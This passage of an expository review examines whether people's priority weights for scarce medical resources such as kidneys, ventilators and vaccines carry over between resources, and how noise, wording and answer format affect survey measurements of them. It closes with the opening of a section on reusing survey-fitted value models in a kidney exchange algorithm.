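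Some of the results on inequality aversion fit this picture. In Costa-Font and Cowell's working paper, people who thought that success depends more on luck than effort gave more egalitarian answers on the 1-to-10 scales for both income and health. Between the two ends of the luck question, answers differed by about 0.26 for income and 0.19 for health on the scale from 0 to 1. The belief made no clear difference to the choices for an imaginary grandchild in 2016, so even the influence of a disposition may depend on how researchers ask the question.

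A single disposition can also push a person's weights in opposite directions. Kappes and colleagues suggested that the reversal they found on obesity came from a wish to prevent deaths. If so, the people with the strongest wish would have penalized obesity most when allocating ventilators and favored it most when allocating vaccines. The two obesity weights would then correlate negatively across people, even though each person applied the same value in both domains. An analyst who knew a person's aim and the medical facts could still predict both answers.

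Knowing a person's aim would still not reveal the size of the weight they apply. A high score for impartial beneficence suggests that someone will oppose giving younger patients priority for ventilators when everyone has the same chance of recovery, but it doesn't show how many percentage points better a 30-year-old's chance of survival would have to be before that person chose them over a 60-year-old. Two people with identical scores on the utilitarianism scale could give very different answers.

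## How much of the difference comes from noise, wording and method?

A person's kidney weights and vaccine weights may differ even if that person holds the same values for both resources. Some of the difference would appear even if a researcher asked the same kidney questions twice, and some comes from the wording of the questions or the way people have to answer them. Only the difference that remains after accounting for these sources can count as an effect of the resource.

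### Asking the same kidney questions again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people who should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, each session had 60 questions about pairs of patients. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, waiting time, ability to work after the transplant and obesity. Six pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers varied the order of the patients and attributes to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize. The results cover the 52 people who answered at least 300 questions.

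Three of the six pairs had an obvious answer, and respondents gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided the respondents, who departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. The article's abstract reports a rate of 10% to 18% for such controversial pairs across both studies. Only five of the 52 respondents never changed an answer.

These percentages understate how often two answers from the same person conflict. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two of those ten answers chosen at random would differ 36% of the time (16 of the 45 possible pairs). Comparisons between domains usually use one answer per question in each domain, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

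Carelessness probably doesn't explain the changes. A pop-up window asked respondents to confirm each choice, and they revised it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer, on average, over the answers that departed from their usual one. The changes were more common when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to score both patients in a pair. For the controversial pairs, a larger gap between the two scores went with more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43).

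Tradeoff ratios are difficult to measure because people answer least consistently on the close choices that reveal the most about those ratios.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, the predictions matched for 80% of pairs when both models were of the same person and 73% when they were of different people. At first sight, a person's answers seem to resemble their own answers from another day only slightly more than they resemble a stranger's.

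Part of the 20% disagreement between models of the same person's sessions comes from imprecision in the models. The researchers simulated respondents who applied one fixed rule without error, and even their session models agreed on only 89% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule precisely. Limited data may therefore explain roughly half of the disagreement. The models used to compare different people were more precise because they used answers from all sessions. With equal amounts of data, the gap between 80% agreement within a person and 73% between people would probably be wider.

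### Noise or a change of mind?

People may also change their answers because their views have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish such changes from noise, using a larger sample. Their 404 respondents completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, comparing pairs of patients with eight attributes each. On average, respondents changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more tradeoffs.

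Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12), but the pattern varied between people. The 147 people with the most stable answers and models tended to rely more and more on the attribute that mattered most to them. Another 153 had unstable answers and models, and kept changing how much weight they gave to different attributes. Another 55 often changed their answers even though their models stayed fairly constant.

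Even these patterns don't show whether a person's answers changed because of noise or because their moral views changed. Someone who comes to rely on one attribute may have worked out what they really care about, or may be tired of reading about eight attributes. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need people's reasons. Averaging many answers helps reduce noise, but if a person has changed their mind, it mixes their old view with their current one.

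People with less stable answers were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's pooled answers, but GPT-2 made more errors for all groups.

That gap alone is not evidence of moral change, because noisy answers are hard to predict at any time. The trend over time is more informative. When models trained on one session were tested on later ones, the error rate for the least stable group rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Constant noise would have kept the error rate flat, so the increase suggests that some people's weights drifted, although growing fatigue could have the same effect.

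Because people's answers can drift within two weeks, a researcher who asks about kidneys in one session and vaccines in a later one could mistake that drift for an effect of the resource.

### The ceiling on person-level transfer

The kidney studies report how often people changed their answers. To work out how strongly a person's weights in two domains could correlate, we need the test-retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, to rate six acts of sacrificing one person to save five on a seven-point scale, and to rate them again 6 to 8 days later. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, averaging 0.66, and 14% of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other. The researchers also collected earlier test-retest results for other moral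 questionnaires, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.82.

Suppose each person's measured weight is their true weight plus a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in measured weights that comes from real differences between people. If the errors in the two domains are unrelated to each other and to the true weights, they make the measured weights more spread out but don't make them move together. The correlation therefore shrinks. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

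observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

The true r is the correlation between people's weights in the two domains without measurement error. If it is 1, the observed correlation equals the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is the highest correlation a researcher could expect to observe. The table shows the average correlation a researcher would observe at different reliabilities.

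| Reliability of kidney weights | Reliability of vaccine weights | Observed if true r = 1 (ceiling) | Observed if true r = 0.8 | Observed if true r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When both surveys are equally reliable, the correlation between a person's kidney weight and vaccine weight cannot exceed that reliability. The kidney weight therefore cannot predict the vaccine weight better than it predicts the same person's kidney weight a week later. The limit is higher if the vaccine survey is more reliable than the kidney survey. For example, a kidney weight with a reliability of 0.50 could correlate up to 0.71 with a perfectly measured vaccine weight.

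Because of this ceiling, the correlation of 0.56 that Asaria and colleagues found between British respondents' answers about income and health inequality may understate how closely the underlying attitudes are related. If both scales had a reliability of 0.66, the true correlation would be 0.56 / 0.66, or about 0.85. If the reliability were only 0.56, the answers would be compatible with identical attitudes in both domains. But people gave both answers in the same survey and on the same kind of scale, so the errors may be related, and the formula would then overestimate the true correlation.

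Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities can give very inaccurate estimates, even when the errors are unrelated. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation, based on realistic values from psychological tests, in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. A corrected correlation from a small survey is therefore weak evidence that weights transfer between domains.

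An attribute can also have a strong average effect and still be of little use for telling individuals apart. *The reliability paradox* describes this problem in psychological tests. If nearly everyone responds to a test similarly, the average effect is easy to reproduce, but there is little real variation between people to measure. The same could happen with survival chances. Suppose people's true weights on a percentage point of survival average 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the error in measuring each person's weight has a standard deviation of 0.02. The reliability is then 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.02²), or 0.2. Two surveys of this kind would show a correlation of only about 0.2 even if each person's true weight were the same in both domains.

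Asking each person more questions would help. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, the researchers repeatedly discarded part of the data from pairs of tests. As the tests became less reliable, the average correlation between them fell below its value in the full data. Many choice experiments ask each person only eight to twelve questions, which may be enough to estimate a population average but leaves individual weights very uncertain.

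#### Noise and averages

Random errors distort population averages much less. If 80% of people truly favor one patient but everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, 74% will choose that patient in the survey (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If people answer less consistently about an unfamiliar resource, their weights will therefore seem weaker, which is one reason to compare ratios. But random errors can't turn a majority into a minority unless people answer wrongly more than half of the time. Noise is therefore a poor explanation for the reversal on obesity that Kappes and colleagues found between ventilators and vaccines.

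### Small changes in wording

Wording, unlike random error, can shift the average answer of a whole population. Strand, Gustavsson and Tinghög (2025), in *Do Moral Views Change during a Crisis?*, compared the effects of wording and situation. They asked 1,404 people in the United Kingdom to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with three principles that Swedish law prescribes for health care. Half first read that a natural catastrophe had left the health system unable to treat everyone. Independently of this, half saw the principles in abstract terms and half in more concrete terms taken from explanations in the same Swedish bill.

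The table gives each effect size as partial η², the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains after excluding the variation due to the other factor.

| Principle | Abstract version | Concrete version | Effect of the catastrophe | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Equal right to care whatever a person's characteristics and function in society | Equal right to care whatever a person's talents, social position, income or age | .006 (lower support) | .001 (no clear effect) |
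| Needs-solidarity | Resources go where the needs are | More resources go to people with the most severe illnesses and worst quality of life | .004 (higher support) | .042 (higher when abstract) |
| Cost-effectiveness | A reasonable relation between costs and effects | A reasonable relation between the use of a limited resource and what it provides | .003 (lower support) | .048 (higher when concrete) |

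Wording explained about ten times as much of the variation in support for needs-solidarity as the catastrophe did, and about sixteen times as much for cost-effectiveness. On the seven-point scale, the catastrophe changed average support by less than a fifth of a point, while wording changed support for these two principles by a little over half a point. The order of the principles stayed the same, with human dignity receiving the most support (an average of 6.20), followed by needs-solidarity (5.58) and cost-effectiveness (4.84).

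When Strand and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, the only effect of the catastrophe that remained statistically significant was the increase in support for needs-solidarity. They had expected a crisis to raise support for efficiency, but that support fell.

We should be careful about concluding that wording generally matters more than circumstances. The description of the catastrophe was only two sentences long, and a real catastrophe might have a much larger effect. The experiment also never changed the resource, so it doesn't measure a domain effect. The two versions of needs-solidarity differ in meaning as well as abstraction. A patient with a mild but easily curable illness arguably needs care, but would not be among the most severely ill.

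Specialists in health care priorities chose both versions to express the same principle, yet the public reacted differently to them. This is a reason for caution when comparing domains. Surveys often have to reword a principle to fit a new resource, as the Swiss survey did for prognosis and the waiting list, and the new wording could easily cause a shift of half a point.

### Matching and choosing

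The way people answer can have an even larger effect than the wording. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020), people first did a matching task. For example, they filled in how many male patients one medical project would have to treat to be exactly as attractive as another that treated 100 female patients. Later they had to choose between the two projects they had made equally attractive. The first study, in Sweden, had a gap of at least a month between the tasks, and the second, in the United States, had no gap.

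In the matching task, 88% of the Swedes and 95% of the Americans valued men and women equally. When those who valued them equally had to choose between treating 100 men and 100 women, 84% of the Swedes and 82% of the Americans chose the women, although the researchers had encouraged them to flip a coin or use a random number generator if they had no preference. Similarly, most people valued foreign patients and compatriots equally when matching, but about nine in ten of them chose their compatriots when they had to choose.

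A survey that used matching would therefore find no weight on sex, and one that used forced choice would find a strong weight in favor of women. If one survey was about kidneys and the other about vaccines, the difference in results would look like an effect of the resource.

Erlandsson and colleagues suggested that people try to give answers they can justify. Valuing everyone equally is easy to justify, but a forced choice rules that answer out, so people pick the option that seems easiest to defend. This fits an older finding, the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute counts for more when people choose between two options than when they adjust one option to make it as good as the other.

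The two methods also gave different results for individuals. Across all the dilemmas, the correlation between a person's average preference in matching and in choice was −0.34 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. The design could produce a negative correlation even if people had not reversed their values. People who valued children more than adults in matching then had to choose between a few children and a larger number of adults, while people who valued adults more had to choose between a few adults and a larger number of children, which made the children easier to choose. In the American study, 66 of the 67 people who had valued adults more chose the children, compared with 96 of the 116 who had valued children more.

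Lemli and Landy (2025) raised another objection in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*. If a person values two projects exactly equally, always choosing the one that helps women may just break the tie, which isn't inconsistent. Their own experiments avoided this problem by offering the same fixed options to everyone who made a choice. One cancer program saved more patients but left them with a painful or unpleasant symptom, and the other saved fewer but removed the symptom.

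Suppose the first program saves 50% of patients and the second saves 46%. In the matching task, a respondent isn't shown the 50% and says the first program would have to save 48% to be as ethical as the second. Since it actually saves 50%, the respondent must prefer it. The table shows how often people preferred the program that saved more patients, excluding answers that expressed no preference.

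| Respondents | Matching | Choosing or rating |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, different people for each method | 85% | 60% |
| Students, same people for both methods | 59% | 44% |

The students' average preference fell on opposite sides of the halfway point depending on the method, although the resource was the same. A model fitted to their matching answers would tend to recommend the program that saved more patients, while one fitted to their choices and ratings would tend to recommend the program that relieved the symptom. Lemli and Landy found no clear difference between choosing and rating, but their samples were too small to rule out a modest one.

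The average shift understates how many students were inconsistent. The students did the two tasks at least 13 days apart. For the pair of programs that involved chest pain, 33% switched toward saving more patients in the matching task and 14% switched the other way, so the average moved by only 19 points although 47% changed sides. Across all nine pairs of programs, 40% to 51% changed sides. Some would probably have switched even if they had done the same task twice, but the experiment didn't test this, so we can't tell how many.

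#### One option at a time or two

People's judgments also depend on whether they see the options together. In another experiment, Lemli and Landy asked people to rate the cancer programs in pairs or one by one. People gave clearly higher ratings to the program that saved more patients when they saw the programs in pairs, but rated the two kinds almost the same when they saw them one by one, perhaps because a survival rate is hard to judge without another to compare it with. About half of the participants failed a comprehension check, which left only 126. Still, the same difference in format may explain part of the gap between actual disaster donations and survey answers about relief.

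### What a study has to hold constant

To call a difference a domain effect, a study needs to use the same answer format for both resources and show the same number of options at once. It should also randomize the order of the options. In the Swedish study by Erlandsson and colleagues, 61% of people chose the first of two identical projects, and the preference disappeared in the American study, which varied the order. The attributes need the same descriptions and range of levels for both resources. If a new resource requires different wording, researchers can try both wordings on one resource to see how much the wording alone changes the answers.

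The same people should judge both resources, or respondents should be randomly assigned to one. Otherwise a difference between doctors and lay people, or between two countries, may be mistaken for a difference between resources. The method may also affect some respondents more than others. In *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues (2021) had medical and economics students choose between patients and between financial clients, and found that medical students were more likely to reverse their preferences when the method changed. Using one format throughout therefore doesn't guarantee that its effect is the same everywhere. A domain effect is more convincing if it appears with both matching and choice than if it appears with only one.

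A study that makes claims about individuals also needs to ask the source questions again, after the same interval that separates the questions in the two domains. Suppose 25% of people favor the younger candidate for a kidney but not for a ventilator, or the reverse. If 20% change their answer when they see the kidney question again, most of the apparent disagreement between the domains is ordinary instability in people's answers. Without the repeat, a researcher might attribute all 25% to the change of resource.

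The Dutch survey by Reeskens and colleagues meets most of these conditions for averages, so noise and answer format are unlikely to explain the change it found in the weight given to age. The difference in information about survival chances could still explain it.

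## Why do weights change with the resource, and should they?

Noise can't easily explain why the weight on obesity changed direction between ventilators and vaccines. A better explanation is that the link between a surface attribute and the reason it matters to a respondent depends on facts about the resource. Surface attributes are the features listed in a questionnaire, such as body weight, age or race. The reason one matters might be how much a person would benefit from the resource, or how badly off they would be without it. The weight on an attribute can therefore change between resources even if the respondent's reasons don't.

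### One attribute, different facts

Kappes and colleagues suspected that people wanted to prevent deaths. This could explain the reversal on obesity, because obesity raises the risk of severe COVID-19 but may also lower the chance of surviving on a ventilator.

The weight people give to age can also change with the resource within a single hospital. Navarick and Moreno (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, asked 431 California students to imagine an emergency department after a mass shooting. Two patients would probably die without immediate treatment, and only one could have it. The students rated how much each patient deserved to go first on a scale from 0 to 5, giving an 8-year-old girl an average of 4.36 and an 80-year-old woman 3.28. The same students then imagined being a nurse when two patients needed help getting to the bathroom and might fall. When both patients had a high risk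 of falling, the preference for the girl disappeared. When both had a moderate risk, the students rated the woman higher, at 4.16 compared with 3.85 for the girl.

The woman's average of 4.16 contains an error, because answers between 0 and 5 with that average can't have a standard deviation of 2.82. The students typed their answers, and a single slip such as 55 would be enough to produce that standard deviation. It would have raised the average by only about 0.12, though, which doesn't account for the whole gap. The students' ratings of whom they would choose also reversed. In the emergency department, the ratings were 4.16 for the girl and 2.52 for the woman, but when the risk of falling was moderate, they were 3.39 for the girl and 3.73 for the woman.

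Navarick and Moreno concluded that bias shrinks when the possible harm to the preferred patient is less severe. That explains why the preference for the girl weakened, but not why it turned into a preference for the woman. An 8-year-old who dies loses far more years of life than an 80-year-old, but a fall is usually more dangerous for an older person. The students may have been trying to prevent the greater harm in both cases.

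### What the resource does and how long it is scarce

A ventilator treats people who are already ill, while a vaccine protects people who mostly aren't. Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022), in *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation*, argued that this changes the relation between need and benefit. The people in most danger from a virus usually gain most from a vaccine, so a single ranking can put the neediest first and also produce the most benefit. But the sickest ventilator patients may be the least likely to survive, and they may need the machine for so long that several other patients miss the chance to use it. Being passed over also tends to be less harmful with a vaccine, since many people can isolate until their turn comes, although poorer people often can't.

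Some resources can be divided. Persad gave the example of donor lungs: transplanting both into one patient can save more years of life, but giving one each to two patients saves more people. A heart can't be split, so a survey about hearts can't show how people make this choice.

The length of the shortage matters too. During a brief shortage, treating the sickest first can save almost everyone, because less urgent patients can wait until supplies recover. When a shortage lasts for years, as with organs, patients who are passed over get sicker and may die waiting. Persad argued that sickest first comes close to a factual mistake if its supporters assume that the less sick will be saved later. Yet lay people in Switzerland and Jordan favored sickest first for kidneys as well as for hospital beds in an epidemic. If Persad is right, their weights should have changed with the resource, so consistency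 across domains can also be a mistake.

Usefulness also depends on the resource. Persad noted that giving antiviral drugs to health workers first can help more patients overall, because workers who recover can treat others. A nurse who receives a kidney may also return to work, but that does little to relieve the shortage of kidneys.

### Scarcity and taking things back

*Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buckwalter and Peterson, 2020) tested whether people's views on allocation depend on whether there is a shortage and whether a patient already has the resource. In April and May 2020, the researchers recruited 1,868 Americans online for three experiments, and 1,450 passed the comprehension checks. In the first experiment, each person read about a hospital that used a single rule to distribute lifesaving resources and had either more than enough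 for everyone or too little. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 whether the policy was good and whether they would choose this hospital, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

In the second experiment, resources were always scarce. The rule applied either to new patients or to taking a resource from one patient and giving it to another. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rule | Experiment 1: plentiful | Experiment 1: scarce | Experiment 2: new patients | Experiment 2: reallocation |
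|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off first | 5.73 | 5.10 | 4.70 | 4.05 |
| Best chance of recovery first | 5.36 | 4.59 | 4.58 | 3.86 |
| First come, first served | 5.08 | 3.50 | 3.53 | 4.54 |
| Most important to society first | 3.38 | 2.23 | 2.69 | 2.32 |

Scarcity lowered support for first come, first served by 1.58 points, from above the neutral midpoint of 4 to below it. Support for worst-off first fell by only 0.63. Some of the decline in every row may come from the question about choosing the hospital, since few people would pick one that is short of lifesaving equipment. But that doesn't explain why first come, first served fell so much further. The order of arrival can decide who lives in a shortage, whereas it mainly decides who waits when there is enough for everyone.

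The two middle columns describe identical conditions in different samples, and their averages differ by up to 0.46 points. Each average comes from only about 50 to 65 people, so the smaller changes in the table are not very reliable.

When following a rule meant taking a resource from a patient who already had it, support for worst-off first and for best chance of recovery first each fell by about 0.7 points. Support for first come, first served rose by one point, but the rule had changed from treating new patients in order of arrival to letting existing patients keep a resource until they recovered or died. The increase therefore suggests that people oppose taking treatment away, rather than that they came to favor treating people in order of arrival. Vaccines can't be taken back once given, so answers about them can't be used to measure this objection.

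### Roles and relationships

Weights can also change with the decision-maker's role. Navarick and Moreno described an earlier study in which people thought it morally better to help a distant relative than a stranger when both were new neighbors. But when a professor had to choose between two students, one of them a distant relative, people thought it better to help the stranger.

Navarick and Moreno's own respondents still favored a relative when they took the role of hospital worker. In the emergency department, they rated their likelihood of choosing a teenage cousin at 4.03 and a teenage stranger at 2.66. When the danger was only a moderate risk of falling, they no longer considered the cousin clearly more deserving, but they still rated themselves more likely to choose her (3.88 against 3.13). People's judgments about what is right may therefore become impartial before their choices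 do.

Roles can differ even when the resource is the same. A living donor may give a kidney to her sister, but an official who distributes kidneys from dead donors must not favor his own sister. Weights elicited from people imagining one role might therefore not predict judgments made in the other.

### Do different goods call for different rules?

Explaining why weights change doesn't show that they should. James Tobin and the philosopher Michael Walzer both argued that different goods should be distributed by different rules. According to Dimand's *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (2003), Tobin wanted to reduce poverty with cash payments that left market prices alone, and to distribute essential goods equally outside the market. Tobin's 1970 article of the same name is the best-known statement of this position, which allows unequal incomes but not the same inequality in access to essentials.

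Persad offered a reason for treating lifesaving goods differently from food or clothing. In many markets, people who would benefit more from a good will pay more for it. But someone who will die without a drug has little reason to save money, even if the drug is unlikely to work, so how much people bid depends mostly on how rich they are.

According to Ronald Dworkin's summary in The New York Review of Books, Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) argues that the social meaning of each kind of good determines the right way to distribute it. In American society, Walzer argued, medical care should be distributed by need, punishment by desert and higher education by talent, and wealth earned in the market should not buy political power. Miller's *Justice for Earthlings* (2013) likewise argues that principles of justice are rooted in particular social contexts.

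Institutions use different rules for different resources. In *Local Justice* (1992), Elster studied how they select students, transplant patients, soldiers, and workers to lay off. Roth (1993), reviewing the book, listed some of the criteria: intensive care is allocated by need, honors by merit, and layoffs in unionized firms by seniority. He added that no concise set of organizing principles emerged from the examples.

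This variety doesn't show that the rules are fair. In the 1993 chapter *Justice and the allocation of scarce resources*, Elster said that he aimed to explain institutions' choices, not evaluate them, and that some arguments for a rule are thinly disguised self-interest. Still, his work includes a case where using the same rule everywhere does harm. Some adoption agencies excluded single parents, working wives, low-income families and people over 40, whatever the child. When many families want to adopt a baby, these criteria at least narrow the pool of applicants. But fewer families seek disabled and minority infants, so the same criteria reduce these children's chances of being adopted at all.

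The way people react to a rule can also justify changing it. Roth reported that American doctors had begun putting fetuses on transplant waiting lists so they would build up waiting time. Most patients get sicker as they wait, but many fetuses with organ defects don't suffer from them until birth. Waiting time had become a worse sign of need, so even someone who cared about need as much as before had a reason to change how waiting time counted.

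#### The demand for a relevant difference

Dworkin objected that Americans don't share one understanding of what medical care means. Their government paid for some care for old and poor people, while richer people bought better care for themselves. One could read this record as support for distributing care by need, by the market or by a mixture of the two. Later survey evidence strengthens his point. Buckwalter and Peterson cited research in Maryland in which 83% of participants from Howard County said that maximizing benefits in triage was always or often acceptable, compared with 33% from East Baltimore.

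In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Walzer replied that people can interpret a shared tradition differently, and that some interpretations are better than others. He also denied that each good must have a single fixed rule. Dworkin, whose review had called justice "our critic not our mirror", answered that choosing the better interpretation requires a standard from outside the tradition.

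His position fits the familiar principle that like cases should be treated alike unless someone can name a relevant difference. The weights for kidneys and vaccines can differ, but the difference needs a reason. For example, a person's body weight could count differently for a vaccine if it increases a danger that the vaccine would reduce, but not merely because the resource is a vaccine. Walzer might answer that the social meaning of a good is itself a relevant difference. The main question is whether a convention can justify different treatment or needs a justification of its own.

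### Race, vaccines and ventilators

Zohny and colleagues examined whether disadvantaged racial groups should get priority for scarce COVID-19 resources. In the first phase of the UK pandemic, Black men were about four times as likely to die of COVID-19 as white men. After adjustment for other risk factors, the death rate among Black people was still almost double that among white people.

For vaccines, Zohny and colleagues proposed "risk equivalence", which gives similar priority to people with a similar risk of serious illness. The British program ranked people largely by age. Under risk equivalence, if people aged 55 to 60 from a minority group faced the same risk as people aged 60 to 65 from the majority, the younger group would move up to the older group's place in the queue. This would direct vaccine to people in greater danger, which would serve both fairness and total benefit.

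For ventilators, fairness and benefit can conflict, because giving priority to patients with a worse prognosis may increase the number of deaths. Zohny and colleagues therefore suggested giving priority only in ties and borderline cases. They used a triage score that the National Health Service had considered but never introduced, under which patients who scored above 8 out of 28 would not have received ventilation. Subtracting one point for racial disadvantage would make a patient with a score of 9 eligible, but it wouldn't change the decision for a patient with a score of 12. The same concern about disadvantage would thus have a large effect on vaccine priority and a small one on ventilator priority.

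Their argument combines risk and injustice, which have different implications for other groups. If race counts because it predicts risk, men and obese people should also get earlier vaccination. If it counts because injustice caused the risk, the case for men is much weaker, since men as a group have benefited from injustice between the sexes. Zohny and colleagues left this question open.

The survey evidence is mixed. Respondents whom Kappes and colleagues asked about vaccines favored men about as often as they favored minority candidates, which fits a concern about risk. But the preference for minority candidates came from people who scored low on a scale of racial prejudice, so some of them may have been thinking about injustice.

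Buckwalter and Peterson's third experiment provides more evidence of a concern about injustice. Each person read about a hospital that gave priority to patients with the best chance of recovery, which disadvantaged one group. The hospital either kept this rule or gave the group the same priority as everyone else, although fewer people overall would then recover. When the disadvantaged group was people of color, changing the rule raised support from 3.90 to 4.91. It made no clear difference for disabled people, the elderly or people with addictions. The description said that each group had a lower chance of recovery because of prior risk factors, so prognosis alone can't explain why the result was different for race.

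Persad rejected allocation by race or any other identity, arguing that it deepens social divisions and does no better than a lottery at maximizing benefits. His point about benefits fails for vaccines if race predicts risk, but his concern about division doesn't depend on the resource. Zohny and colleagues accepted part of that concern, warning that absolute priority for minorities could increase mistrust if people thought they were being used to test an unproven vaccine.

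One could also object that race only stands in for poverty or poor health, and that officials should use those directly. Zohny and colleagues replied that nobody knows all the factors that make some groups more vulnerable. Better measurements would weaken that reply, and with it the case for using race as a sign of risk, but not the argument from injustice.

### Can the reasons stay fixed?

A natural compromise is that people's basic reasons stay the same but apply differently to each resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for something similar in ethics, noting that an ultimate moral norm need not be the rule that institutions follow, because officials may lack the knowledge or ability to apply it correctly. Someone could always care about preventing harm, helping the worst-off and not taking away what a patient already has, while the facts about each resource determine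 how much age or obesity counts.

The compromise explains the reversals on obesity and age in the hospital study, and it meets the requirement for a relevant difference. It also fits the Dutch survey by Reeskens and colleagues, in which respondents penalized people for ignoring travel advice almost equally when allocating intensive care and vaccines. Presumably the trip seemed just as blameworthy whichever resource was being allocated.

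An analyst can reconcile the compromise with almost any result by inventing another hidden reason. To make it testable, researchers have to name the reasons, and the facts that connect them to attributes, before they see the answers. Suppose they tell respondents exactly how many years of life each candidate would gain, how likely the benefit is and what happens to the person who is passed over. If the weights still change when only the name of the resource changes, that counts against the compromise. A change in the tradeoff between the reasons would also count against it, for example if people accepted twice as many deaths to help the worst-off with one resource as with another.

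Some results already seem hard to reconcile with the compromise. Kneer and Hannikainen's hospital and fire stories had the same structure, but people objected to withdrawing help only in the hospital story. A defender of fixed reasons could say that patients have a special claim to oxygen they are already using, but that claim needs evidence beyond the result it is meant to explain. Abásolo and Tsuchiya's respondents would give up more to equalize weeks without income than to equalize the same number of weeks of illness. This may be because a week without income harms people differently from a week of illness. The result conflicts with the compromise only if respondents care more about equality itself when the loss is income.

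If respondents knew all the relevant facts and their weights still differed between resources, Walzer could attribute the remaining difference to the social meaning of the goods. Dworkin would ask whether that difference was fair, which a survey couldn't settle.

### How much should public preferences count?

People who answer a survey about allocation usually consider the case and try to work out what is fair, without looking up what other people think. Persad took this as another reason why surveys can't settle what is fair. He was equally skeptical of polling doctors. Doctors know which drugs prevent organ rejection, but that doesn't make them experts on how society should weigh age against urgency, and their training often encourages them to focus on their own patients. So we can't conclude that Swiss practitioners' answers were better than lay people's just because they varied more by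 resource.

Persad cited the Condorcet jury theorem to support his view that unpopular positions need a better argument. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. The original theorem also requires independent judgments, but respondents who read the same misleading wording or share the same stereotype may all make the same mistake.

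The case for considering public opinion is stronger when the question is how an allocation system will work in practice. Persad described John Rawls's view that a policy isn't just if only people with superhuman altruism could sustain it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed, arguing that limits on altruism affect what a government can achieve but not what justice is. On either view, a policy that people won't accept may fail. Persad gave the example of a rule excluding patients with certain diseases from transplants, which could anger their families enough to make the whole system less effective. Buckwalter and Peterson added that people may stay away from hospitals whose triage policies they dislike.

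Even so, an easily accepted policy can be worse than a fairer one that is harder to introduce. Persad therefore wanted researchers to use interviews as well as surveys to find out why people hold their views. Those reasons would also help predict people's views about another resource. For example, someone who ranks an obese patient lower for a ventilator because they blame the patient for being overweight probably won't rank an obese person higher for a vaccine.

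## What happens when a value model is reused outside the domain it was fitted on?

A value model can mispredict judgments in a new domain even if the people who supplied the original answers are perfectly consistent. For example, people's judgments about kidneys might predict their own judgments about vaccines, while a model built from their kidney answers mispredicts them. This can happen because a model usually includes an attribute, such as age, but not the reason it mattered to respondents.

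### From survey answers to a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm decides who swaps with whom, and sometimes several sets of swaps produce the same number of transplants. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers to break such ties.

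First, 100 online workers said which features of a patient a kidney policy ought to consider. They most often named age, health-related behavior and general health. Another 289 workers then chose between pairs of invented patients. There were eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each worker judged all 28 possible pairs, which gave 8,092 choices.

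From these choices the researchers estimated a score p for each patient with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = pA / (pA + pB)

A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81%, of people would choose the first patient over the second. If each score equals exp(b·x), this formula is the same as the logit model used in most choice experiments.

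Freedman and colleagues also fitted this attribute-based version. Their table sorts the patients by popularity but lists the scores by patient number, so six of the eight scores are in the wrong row. Under this model, the score of a patient with two drawbacks must equal the product of the scores for each drawback alone. The scores fit this rule only after they are moved to the correct rows. The corrected weights are −2.42 for being 70 rather than 30, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −1.23 for skin cancer.

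The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients alike. It then chooses the solution with the highest total score from those with that many transplants. The researchers did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants because they had not asked survey respondents whether two high-scoring patients should come before three low-scoring ones.

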